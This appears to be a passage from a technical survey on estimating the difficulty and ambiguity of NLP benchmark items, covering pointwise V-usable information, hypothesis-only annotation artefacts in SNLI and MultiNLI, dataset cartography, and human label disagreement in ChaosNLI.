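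The average PVI over a held-out set estimates the dataset's V-usable information, and a higher average means the dataset is easier for that family of models. With three equally common labels, the average cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which it reaches only if the model gives every gold label a probability of 1. In theory, the average also cannot fall below 0, because the family includes models that ignore the input. A single item's PVI has the same upper limit but no lower limit, so a few very bad predictions can noticeably lower the average.

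### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should be impossible to tell without the premise, except where general knowledge settles it. In 2018 two teams checked this on the inference benchmarks. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network:

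| Accuracy | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. A classifier that could identify the label of half the items and guessed among three labels on the rest would score 67%. By this rough calculation, a classifier can identify the label from the hypothesis alone for about half the items in SNLI and about 30% in MultiNLI.

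The clues, which Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts, come from the way crowdworkers wrote the sentences. To write something that was definitely true, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall". For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or said people were sleeping when the caption described them doing something. Length is also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

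Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, and their hypothesis-only network beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote on request. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses from different models contain similar clues.

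PVI expresses the same problem in bits and allows a comparison of different parts of the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on several altered versions of SNLI and averaged the PVI for each gold label:

| What the model sees | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
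| Only the words that the sentences share | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The premise alone doesn't help a model predict the label, because each premise was paired with a hypothesis for every label. Averaged over the three labels, the hypothesis alone provides 0.57 of the 1.19 bits of usable information, and adding the premise provides the other 0.62. Word order contributes less than 0.1 bits, although it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a model can evidently do well on SNLI while making little use of grammar.

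A single word can greatly affect a model's prediction. When Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted "Nobody" from contradiction items without retraining the model, the log-probability of the gold label fell by 7.3 bits on average, equivalent to its probability falling to less than a hundredth of its original value.

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to split each test set. Items that it got right without the premise were "easy", and the others were "hard". The best of the three full models that they tested scored as follows:

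| | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 76.5% | 86.8% | 64.4% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. This is probably right, but the gap somewhat overstates the effect. A mislabelled item is likely to be in the hard part, because the clues in its hypothesis point to a different label. A model that reads both sentences correctly will also be marked wrong on it.

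Dropping easy items from the training data can create new artefacts. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that an item is entailment or neutral. It also discards many good examples, such as items that rely on knowing that a dog is an animal. A gentler approach keeps the easy items but gives them less weight in training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that this raised SNLI accuracy by 0.20 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of the method, though, because the test set contains the same artefacts as the training set and models can score higher by using them.

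### Questions that need little reading

SQuAD does much better on this kind of check. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained a network called QANet on versions of SQuAD with one part missing. To remove the question, they paired each passage with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the answers to all of its questions among them. F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage.

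Other reading tests of the time did worse. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a preposition, one of Kaushik and Lipton's networks scored 56.9% without the 20 sentences and 55.2% with them. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness, because a system can often pick the right option from general knowledge. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, found that systems beat chance with no access to the passage. SQuAD questions may also be easier to answer without the passage now than in 2018. QANet had little knowledge of the world, whereas current language models have probably trained on the Wikipedia articles behind the questions and could answer some questions from memory.

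A system may also need the passage but hardly any of the question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, trained a network on SQuAD 1.1 and gave it only the first few words of each question:

| Words of the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| All | 77.2 |
| First four | 44.6 |
| First two | 25.0 |
| First one | 14.9 |

One question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, so the word "When" is enough to find the answer.

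Word matching is another shortcut. For 76% of the questions, the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The network's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others. Sugawara and colleagues then defined a hard subset of questions that offered neither shortcut. The network scored zero on these when given only two words of the question, and the answer was outside the most similar sentence. This subset contained 15.7% of the questions, and F1 on it was 45.2. Some of the drop is due to the selection, which excludes every question on which the network scored above zero with two words.

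To see what made the hard questions hard, the team read 30 questions from each subset. Among those they judged valid, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy questions and 22% of the hard ones, while background knowledge was necessary for 23% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones. Four of the 30 hard questions, compared with one of the 30 easy ones, had either several possible answers that the key did not cover or no single correct answer. The samples are small, but they suggest that selecting questions for difficulty also selects questions with an unreliable key.

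### What low PVI picks out

The same mixture appears among the SNLI items with the lowest PVI. On the test set, items that BERT-base got right had an average PVI 3.03 bits higher than items it got wrong. The ten hardest items had PVIs between −7.6 and −10.0. If the empty-input model gave each label a probability of one third, BERT-base gave the gold labels of these ten items probabilities between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 3,000.

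Ethayarajh and colleagues marked some of the ten as possibly mislabelled. In one, the premise describes a woman laughing, the hypothesis is "The woman is not laughing", and the gold label is entailment. Another item pairs "Women enjoying a game of table tennis" with "Women are playing ping pong". Its label is correct, but its PVI is −8.7, apparently because BERT-base failed to connect two names for the same game. In a third, two girls kiss a man on the cheeks, the hypothesis is "Two girls kiss", and the label is contradiction, which makes sense only if the hypothesis means that the girls kiss each other. PVI alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a gap in the model's vocabulary or a sentence with two readings.

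For balanced three-way labels, PVI is closely tied to accuracy. A negative value means the gold label has less than a third of the probability, so another label has more and the model is wrong. A value above log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, means the gold label has more than half and the model is right. Predictions must therefore turn from wrong to right somewhere between 0 and 0.58 bits, and Ethayarajh and colleagues observed the change at about 0.5 bits. *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023) uses the share of items with negative PVI to compare fact-checking datasets. On balanced three-way data, this share counts only the errors in which the gold label has less than a third of the probability.

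Items on which more annotators chose the gold label also had a higher average PVI, but the link is weak for individual items. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that published PVI values correlated with annotator agreement at 0.34 on SNLI and 0.32 on MultiNLI. Difficulty estimates from IRT can be just as far from human ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between the two on most of its datasets.

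### Changing the seed or the model

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SNLI with four random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples. The PVI values from any two runs correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. Between different models (BERT-base, its smaller version DistilBERT, BART-base and GPT-2), the correlations on SNLI were above 0.80. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore be the same noise that makes two runs of one model differ.

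These figures are encouraging, but the four models are all small transformers from 2018 and 2019, so they are a narrow test of what happens when the model family changes. The figures are also Pearson correlations, which give extreme values the most weight. They can be high because all the models fail the same few hundred items badly, even if the order of the many easy items is close to random. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that contains less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

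PVI also depends on how long the model is trained. For BERT-base, PVI after one epoch correlated at 0.91 with PVI after two epochs, but at 0.76 with PVI after ten. By the tenth epoch the models had overfitted. Their accuracy on the SNLI test set had fallen only slightly, but their usable information was at its lowest, because the probability of the gold label dropped long before the predicted label changed.

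A high correlation can still leave the rank of a single item uncertain. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much rankings changed between training runs for a range of related difficulty scores, such as average loss during training. They used image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, a second set of five runs moved the typical picture by 3% to 10% of the ranking, and 5% to 20% of pictures switched between the easier and harder halves. Harder pictures, the ones people usually want to identify, generally varied more between runs.

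Kwok and colleagues also found that changing the architecture altered the difficulty of many pictures by more than chance could explain. Scores on eight well-chosen pictures were enough to distinguish two kinds of network. These results may not carry over exactly to sentence pairs, but they suggest averaging PVI over several seeds before calling an item hard, and naming the model whenever reporting a value.

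### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a very large model twice takes a lot of compute, so Lu and colleagues replace the two fine-tuned copies with two prompts to the same model. One prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new item, and the other contains the same example labels with all the inputs left blank. Each label has a number, so the answer is a single token, and PVI is again the difference between the two log-probabilities of the gold label.

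The team tried models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on seven datasets. The largest, a version of GPT-3, answered 67% of its SNLI items correctly. It answered none of the items in the lowest fifth by PVI correctly, compared with 99.7% of those in the highest fifth. This shows that the calculation works as intended but is weak evidence of anything more, because the probability of the gold label largely determines both PVI and correctness.

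PVI values from prompting are not comparable with those from fine-tuning. The SNLI items that GPT-3 answered correctly had an average PVI of 2.5 bits, well above the limit of 1.58 for a comparison model that has learned the label frequencies. The prompt with blank inputs must have given those gold labels much less than a third of the probability, perhaps because it favoured one of the numbers used as labels. Lu and colleagues advise comparing the values only with each other.

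Even the relative values depend on the prompt. When the solved examples changed, the median correlation between two sets of PVI values was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. When the number of examples changed, the median was 0.74, with 30% below 0.3. Lu and colleagues call the estimates stable partly because the average PVI did not differ significantly between sets of examples, but two prompts can give the same average and still rank the items completely differently.

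Models with similar architectures and training data agreed much better with each other than dissimilar models did, such as the smallest GPT-2 and the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca. On the first 500 SNLI test items, PVI from GPT-3 correlated with annotator agreement at 0.17, compared with 0.37 for PVI from a fine-tuned BERT. On MultiNLI, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, respectively. For most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the correlation was negative. Lu and colleagues conclude that prompting does not strictly replace the original method, and they recommend fine-tuning for smaller models.

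PVI is also harder to compute for the many current models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the gold label depends on the reasoning the model produces in each attempt, so a single PVI value would require averaging over many attempts. Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities at all.

Asking a model directly how hard an item is would avoid these problems, but the answers are not very reliable. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' ratings with the measured difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 had the best agreement, 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate the questions as easier than they were.

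## Ambiguity as fluctuation during training

PVI compares two models at the end of training. Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, records the probability that a single model assigns to the gold label after every training epoch. Ambiguous items are those for which this probability varies a lot.

### Confidence, variability and correctness

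Let p₁ to p_E be the probabilities of an item's gold label after each of E epochs. Three numbers summarise them:

- Confidence is their mean, μ = (1/E) Σ p.
- Variability is their standard deviation, σ = √((1/E) Σ (p − μ)²).
- Correctness is the share of epochs in which the gold label is the model's top choice.

Here are three invented inference items, each followed over five epochs:

| Probability of the gold label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
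|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88, 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.6 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, 0.09, 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 | Hard-to-learn |

The model labels the second item correctly in epochs 2 and 4, and also in epoch 5 if the other half of the probability is split between the two wrong labels. The first and third items have the same variability, although the model always labels one correctly and the other incorrectly. Items with low variability therefore include both the easiest and the hardest, and only confidence separates them.

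A data map plots every item by its variability and confidence. Most SNLI items are in the easy-to-learn corner. In one of them, one sentence describes a girl examining a rock, the other describes two men drafting a speech, and the label is contradiction. A hard-to-learn pair has a group of men in a blue car as its premise and "One woman is driving the blue car" as its hypothesis, and its gold label, entailment, is wrong. In an ambiguous pair, a woman in a blue apron may or may not be wearing a red dress.

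An item's confidence limits its variability. For probabilities with mean μ, the variance cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so an item with a confidence of 0.9 has a variability of at most 0.3, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5. Variability also does not depend on the order of the epochs. An item whose probability rises through 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has the same variability, 0.27, as the ambiguous item in the table. A high value can therefore mean either that the prediction fluctuated or that the model learned the item late.

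### Training on the most ambiguous third

Swayamdipta and colleagues wanted to know which items a model learns most from. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly pre-trained version of BERT, on a full training set and ranked the items by variability and by confidence. They then trained a fresh copy on only the third with the highest variability or the third with the lowest confidence. Besides SNLI and MultiNLI, they used WinoGrande, in which a model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence.

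They tested each model on items from the same dataset and on a separately built test. For the inference models this was NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,105 handcrafted pairs, and for the WinoGrande models it was the older Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training items | SNLI | Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | Diagnostics, after MultiNLI | WinoGrande | WSC |
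|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the ambiguous third beat training on a random third in every column. It also beat training on the full set on the separate tests, by 1.6 to 1.9 points. These gains are small, amounting to about 20 items on NLI Diagnostics, and the inference figures are the best of three runs. Stronger evidence comes from QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Training on the ambiguous third of QNLI raised accuracy on 5,324 adversarial items from 81.7% to 83.9%.

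Training still worked with the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, but with 17% or less the model performed at chance, even though it learned something from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy-to-learn items made training succeed again. Easy items apparently help a model get started, even if it learns little from them later.

Later experiments found larger drops in accuracy within the original distribution. *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics* (Sar-Shalom and Schwartz, 2023) repeated the selection with a newer model, DeBERTa-large, on six datasets. Training on the ambiguous third instead of all items lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 91.0% on SNLI, from 84.0% to 80.7% on WinoGrande, and from 87.0% to 63.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on tests from other datasets still rose in six of eight comparisons.

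Training on ambiguous examples did not improve accuracy in every setting. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, trained DeBERTaV3-large on MultiNLI and tested it on three rounds of inference pairs that people had written to fool models. Training on the full data gave accuracies of 59.9%, 45.1% and 42.1%, and training on only the most ambiguous third gave 59.0%, 46.1% and 41.9%. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs.

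Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, used HANS, which tests whether a model predicts entailment whenever two sentences share their words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers trained models on easy MultiNLI items and then added ambiguous ones. RoBERTa-large did well on HANS early in training but stopped doing so before it reached 60% on MultiNLI. It did well on both tests when trained on about a quarter of the data, chosen from the hard-to-learn items. BERT-base never did well on both, even when trained on items selected for it.

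Model strength seems to matter most for hard-to-learn items. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) trained the small DistilRoBERTa on SNLI. Its test accuracy was 89.8% when trained on all the data, 88.9% on the ambiguous third and 58.6% on the hard-to-learn third, whereas RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8% when trained on its hard-to-learn third. The hard-to-learn items differed between the two models, but a weak model probably also has more trouble learning from items that are difficult or mislabelled.

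Keeping all the data and giving extra weight to ambiguous items avoids much of the risk. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz included the most variable quarter of items three times and the rest once. This raised average accuracy over ordinary training by 0.35 points on in-distribution data and 0.95 points on out-of-distribution data. They computed variability differently, starting each measurement from a fresh model.

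### Wrong labels in the hard-to-learn region

Mislabelled items should have low confidence for the same reason that they often have low PVI. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues changed the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training items, all from the easy-to-learn region, and retrained RoBERTa-large. The relabelled items then had much lower confidence, and some also became more variable.

They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the altered items from confidence alone. It separated altered and unaltered items perfectly on a balanced test set. A classifier that used only variability reached an F1 of 70%. The test favoured confidence, because a wrong label on an otherwise easy item is about the simplest kind of error to detect.

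On the original data, the confidence classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande items and about 15,000 of more than 500,000 SNLI items. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. On SNLI, they judged 76% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged items. On WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. Confidence is therefore useful for choosing which items to recheck, but about a quarter of the flagged SNLI items were just hard for the model. The researchers also counted errors and ambiguous items together, so the check does not show how many labels were wrong.

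### Seeds, epochs and architecture

Variability changes when the same model is trained again with another seed. On WinoGrande, variability had an average correlation of at least 0.75 across five runs of RoBERTa-large. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) measured the reliability of variability for image classifiers, which is the share of the differences between items that would reappear with a new seed. The reliability from one run was 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on CIFAR-10. A score based on the size of the error early in training had a reliability of only 0.58 and 0.55.

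Averaging over several runs helps. If one run has reliability ρ, the average of K runs has

ρ_K = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, three runs give 0.90. The extra computation is justified for examining single items, but one run may be enough to compare large groups.

The result also depends on which epochs are counted. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained for five or six epochs and counted all of them. Li and Ni left out the first five as a warm-up, which removes much of the initial rise that every learned item goes through. On WinoGrande, variability from a run that stopped early correlated well with variability from a full run, so training does not have to continue to the end.

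The choice of model used to select ambiguous items matters most when that model is weak. Du and colleagues compared the third of items that DeBERTaV3 models of three sizes each selected as ambiguous. Models of different sizes shared only slightly fewer items than two runs of the same size did. Much weaker models, however, selected different items, which were less useful for training. DeBERTaV3-large scored 42.5% on the first adversarial round when trained on items selected by TinyBERT, compared with 59.0% when trained on its own selection and 62.0% when trained on BERT-large's.

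Variability is high both when a model learns an item late and when its predictions go back and forth. A capable model gets the easy items right in the first epoch, so the probability it assigns to their correct labels stays high, while that probability rises gradually for difficult items. TinyBERT learns the easy items gradually and hardly learns the difficult ones, so the easy items have high variability and the difficult ones stay at a low, steady probability. The same item can therefore be ambiguous for one model and easy-to-learn for another.

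### Items the model does not train on

All these values are for items the model trained on, and each epoch raises the probability of their gold labels. Even a wrong label can get a high probability once the model has memorised it. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn that difficulty scores depend on whether the model has trained on the item. Swayamdipta and colleagues added SNLI's development items to the training data before computing their variability.

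Kovatchev and Lease fine-tuned BERT on the training set for ten epochs and recorded the probability of each development item's gold answer after every epoch. Because the model was not trained on the development items, their probabilities could change only through what it learned from other items. A wrong gold label is therefore more likely to stay at a low probability, since the model cannot memorise it.

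Their script does not use the plain standard deviation. With v for the variance and n for the number of epochs, it computes

√(v + v² / (n − 1))

For the invented ambiguous item, this gives 0.275 instead of 0.273. The result always increases with v, so the ranking stays the same. A more important uncertainty is which model they used, because they report BERT-base in the main text of their paper and BERT-large in the appendix.

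Ten epochs is also a long time for fine-tuning. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base had overfitted SNLI by then, so some of the variability of evaluation items may come from overfitting. A SQuAD item can also look ambiguous when probability shifts between two spans that refer to the same event, such as "Storms" and "Storms in the winter of 1891", but only one counts as the gold answer.

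Sar-Shalom and Schwartz scored training items before the model had trained on them. They trained five fresh copies of the model for one epoch each, with the items in a different random order for each copy, and recorded each item's probability when the copy first reached it. This measures variation between runs instead of within one. It adds some noise, since a copy that reaches an item early in the epoch has had less training than one that reaches it late.

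### Substitutes for prompted models

A model that answers from a prompt, without fine-tuning, has no training epochs on the benchmark to compare. The closest substitute would be saved versions of the model from its pre-training, like those Hofmann and colleagues used to test Fluid Benchmarking. Outsiders have no access to such versions for most commercial models.

Repeated sampling is easier, but it measures how a model divides its probability between answers at one moment, not how the gold label's probability varies during training. If a model answers with a single label and gives the gold label a probability of 0.5, about half of its sampled answers will be correct. Yet the probability could have been 0.5 after every training epoch, which would make variability 0. For single-label answers, one set of output probabilities already provides the same information as sampling. For a model that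 reasons before answering, samples also show how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

Another option is to change the prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses 10 to 50 variations per benchmark, including paraphrases, reordered answer options and different solved examples. Li and Ni gave 15 open models the same multiple-choice questions under 32 prompt settings, which combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the options, and either no solved examples or two. They found that a single setting is a poor measure of how hard an item is for a model. Its reliability was at most 0.65 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and at most 0.62 on three other benchmarks. On those three, averaging over all 32 settings raised reliability to at least 0.91 in every case where a single setting's reliability was at least 0.2.

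A data map built from such variations would need the probability of the gold label under each prompt, because right-or-wrong answers do not provide a useful second axis. If a model answers an item correctly under a share s of the prompts, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), so the average fully determines the variability. For example, an item with 8 correct answers out of 32 and one with 24 both have a standard deviation of 0.43.

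Changing the prompt can also reveal problems with the format that have little to do with the item. The average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when Li and Ni put two solved examples directly before each question. It was 89% when they presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat and kept the options in their original order. Many items would look ambiguous across these settings only because the model handled one format badly.

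It is unclear whether prompt variation and training variability pick out the same items. Li and Ni studied both, but measured training variability on pictures and prompt variation on questions. A related comparison gives some reason to expect only partial agreement. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared variability over epochs with the spread in a trained network's predictions when random parts of it are switched off, a standard way of estimating a model's uncertainty. On WinoGrande's development items, the two measures correlated at only 0.39, although both came from models fine-tuned on the same task. The correlation may be low partly because the training data included these items for the first measure but not for the second.

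## Ambiguity as disagreement among human readers

A model's predictions may fluctuate on an item that every human reader finds clear. The usual evidence of human ambiguity is a split vote, but careless annotators also produce these. One way to tell the difference is to collect many more labels and check whether the same split recurs.

### Reproducible disagreement

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each worker's ratings because some people use the ends of a slider more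 than others.

If a pair has one true answer and the disagreement is noise, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer, perhaps a wide one if the pair is hard. If readers understand the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings of each pair and fitted both a single normal curve and a mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal curves, to the rest. The fitting procedure chose the number of curves in the mixture. They then compared how probable each model made the ten held-out ratings, since a mixture that had only fitted chance patterns in the other ratings would do worse on these.

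For most pairs the two models did equally well, so one answer summarises the ratings. Where they differed, the mixture was almost always better. In 20% of the pairs, a second curve had a weight above 0.2, and very few pairs needed a third. In one pair with two clusters of ratings, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

The test shows that the disagreement is reproducible, but not that both answers are defensible. If a fifth of readers overlook the same "not", their ratings also form a second cluster. Distinguishing such errors from valid disagreement requires the annotators' reasons as well as their ratings.

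Adding context did not reduce the disagreement in a smaller experiment, where workers compared two words, two sentences that contained them, or a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain the higher variance. However, tired readers should produce scattered ratings rather than two clusters, and the advantage of the mixture over the single curve also roughly doubled between words and sentences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of single words, but that a paragraph gives them more information from which to draw different conclusions.

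### A hundred labels per item

ChaosNLI applies the same idea to the standard three labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items, 1,599 MultiNLI items and 1,532 αNLI items, or 464,500 labels in total. In αNLI, people choose the more likely of two explanations for an event. For SNLI and MultiNLI, ChaosNLI includes only items on which just three of the five original annotators had agreed, so it does not represent either benchmark as a whole.

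Agreement between annotators is no use for checking quality when disagreement is the thing to measure. The team therefore tested workers on a separate set of items that at least 95% of people label the same way:

- Workers had to label five of these items correctly before they could start. About 40% of the applicants for the SNLI and MultiNLI tasks failed.
- They then practised on 10 to 12 more and had to get at least 75% right.
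- During the real work, about one item in ten was a hidden check. The system blocked workers who fell below 75% or made four mistakes in a row.

The remaining workers' accuracy on the check items levelled off at around 92%. A few dissenting votes on an item may therefore be mistakes, but mistakes at this rate cannot produce an even split.

The majority of the 100 new labels differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. Two examples show how little the original votes could tell:

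| Item | Original votes | Entropy | New votes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise. "The person is falling to safety with the parachute" | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 0.97 bits | 50 entailment, 50 neutral | 1.00 bits |
| A man sees Adrin's hands cocking two pistols. "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols" | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 0.97 bits | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction | 0.37 bits |

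For the second item, the new entropy is

0.94 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.37

where the second number in each product is −log₂ p. The two items look equally divisive in the original data, but people are evenly split on one and nearly unanimous on the other.

Five votes are too few to estimate entropy well. With three possible labels, they can produce only five different values: 0, 0.72, 0.97, 1.37 and 1.52 bits. The estimates also tend to be too low. If readers are evenly split between two labels, the true entropy is 1 bit, but five votes give 0.83 bits on average. If readers are split 94/5/1 across the three labels, five votes are unanimous 73% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 in those cases.

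The vote shares are unreliable too. If h is the true share of readers who choose a label, the expected squared error of m independent votes, summed over the labels, is

(1 − Σ h²) / m

as Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, set out. For an even split between two labels, this is 0.1 with five votes and 0.005 with 100. With five votes, each share is typically off by about 22 percentage points, so the gold label itself is often a matter of luck. When 60% of readers prefer one of two labels, a panel of five chooses the other 32% of the time.

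Chance may not account for all the changed labels. Five readers drawn from the 94/5/1 population would vote three to two for neutral only about once in 900 tries. In MultiNLI, the number of items with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741, while in SNLI the number with a neutral majority rose from 677 to 813. The new workers may have applied somewhat different standards from the original ones. Even with 100 labels per item, the majority label can change from one group to another. When a second group of 100 people labelled a sample of 200 items from each set, their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items.

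Nie and colleagues then tested BERT, RoBERTa and several similar models against the new majority labels. On SNLI and MultiNLI items grouped by entropy, accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the groups with the most agreement to about 0.5 in those with the least. On the most divided items, some models did no better than always choosing the most common label. Low accuracy on these items is weak evidence about the models' understanding, because even a perfect reader would match the majority label only about half the time on an item split 50/50.

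### Reasons for disagreement on entailment

To find out why people disagree, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and another 60 that had no gold label. They identified ten reasons, which fall into three groups. The votes are ChaosNLI's, in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction:

| Source | Reasons | Example | Votes |
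|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | Loose or multiple word meanings; something suggested but not stated; something taken for granted; a likely but uncertain conclusion; typos and fragments | "What changed?" / "Nothing changed." | 4, 76, 20 |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Whether both sentences refer to the same person or event; which time the hypothesis refers to; hypotheses that are questions | "Where is art?" / "What is the place of virtue?" | 1, 59, 40 |
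| Annotators' habits | Accepting small additions; choosing entailment because the sentences share many words | The hypothesis repeats a statistic from the premise and adds "said the report" | 97, 3, 0 |

The question "What changed?" presupposes that something did, so "Nothing changed" can count as a contradiction. It can also count as neutral, because the question does not state that anything changed. In the example about art, the guidelines are at fault because they require annotators to judge whether the hypothesis is true, which makes no sense for a question.

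The most common reason for disagreement was that a conclusion was likely but uncertain. This reason on its own accounted for 29% of the items in the main round of annotation that had an identifiable reason. Word meaning accounted for 17%, and doubts about whether the sentences refer to the same thing for 12%. One annotator developed the categories, and a second applied them to 110 items with reasonable agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

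The last example in the table shows that an item can have a source of disagreement without dividing people much. Strictly speaking, the premise does not mention a report, but 97 of 100 people accepted the addition. A unanimous vote therefore does not prove that an item has only one reading.

Readers can also split because they differ on how likely a conclusion must be to count as entailment, or because they interpret the sentences differently. In one item, Sir James nods after someone calls something absurd, and the hypothesis is that he thinks it is absurd. Of 100 people, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. They may all have understood the sentences the same way and thought the conclusion fairly likely, with some rounding up to entailment and others down to neutral. In other items, the sentences have two meanings, and each reader is sure of the answer under the meaning they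 noticed. Entropy does not distinguish these cases, and only in the second is the item ambiguous in the usual sense.

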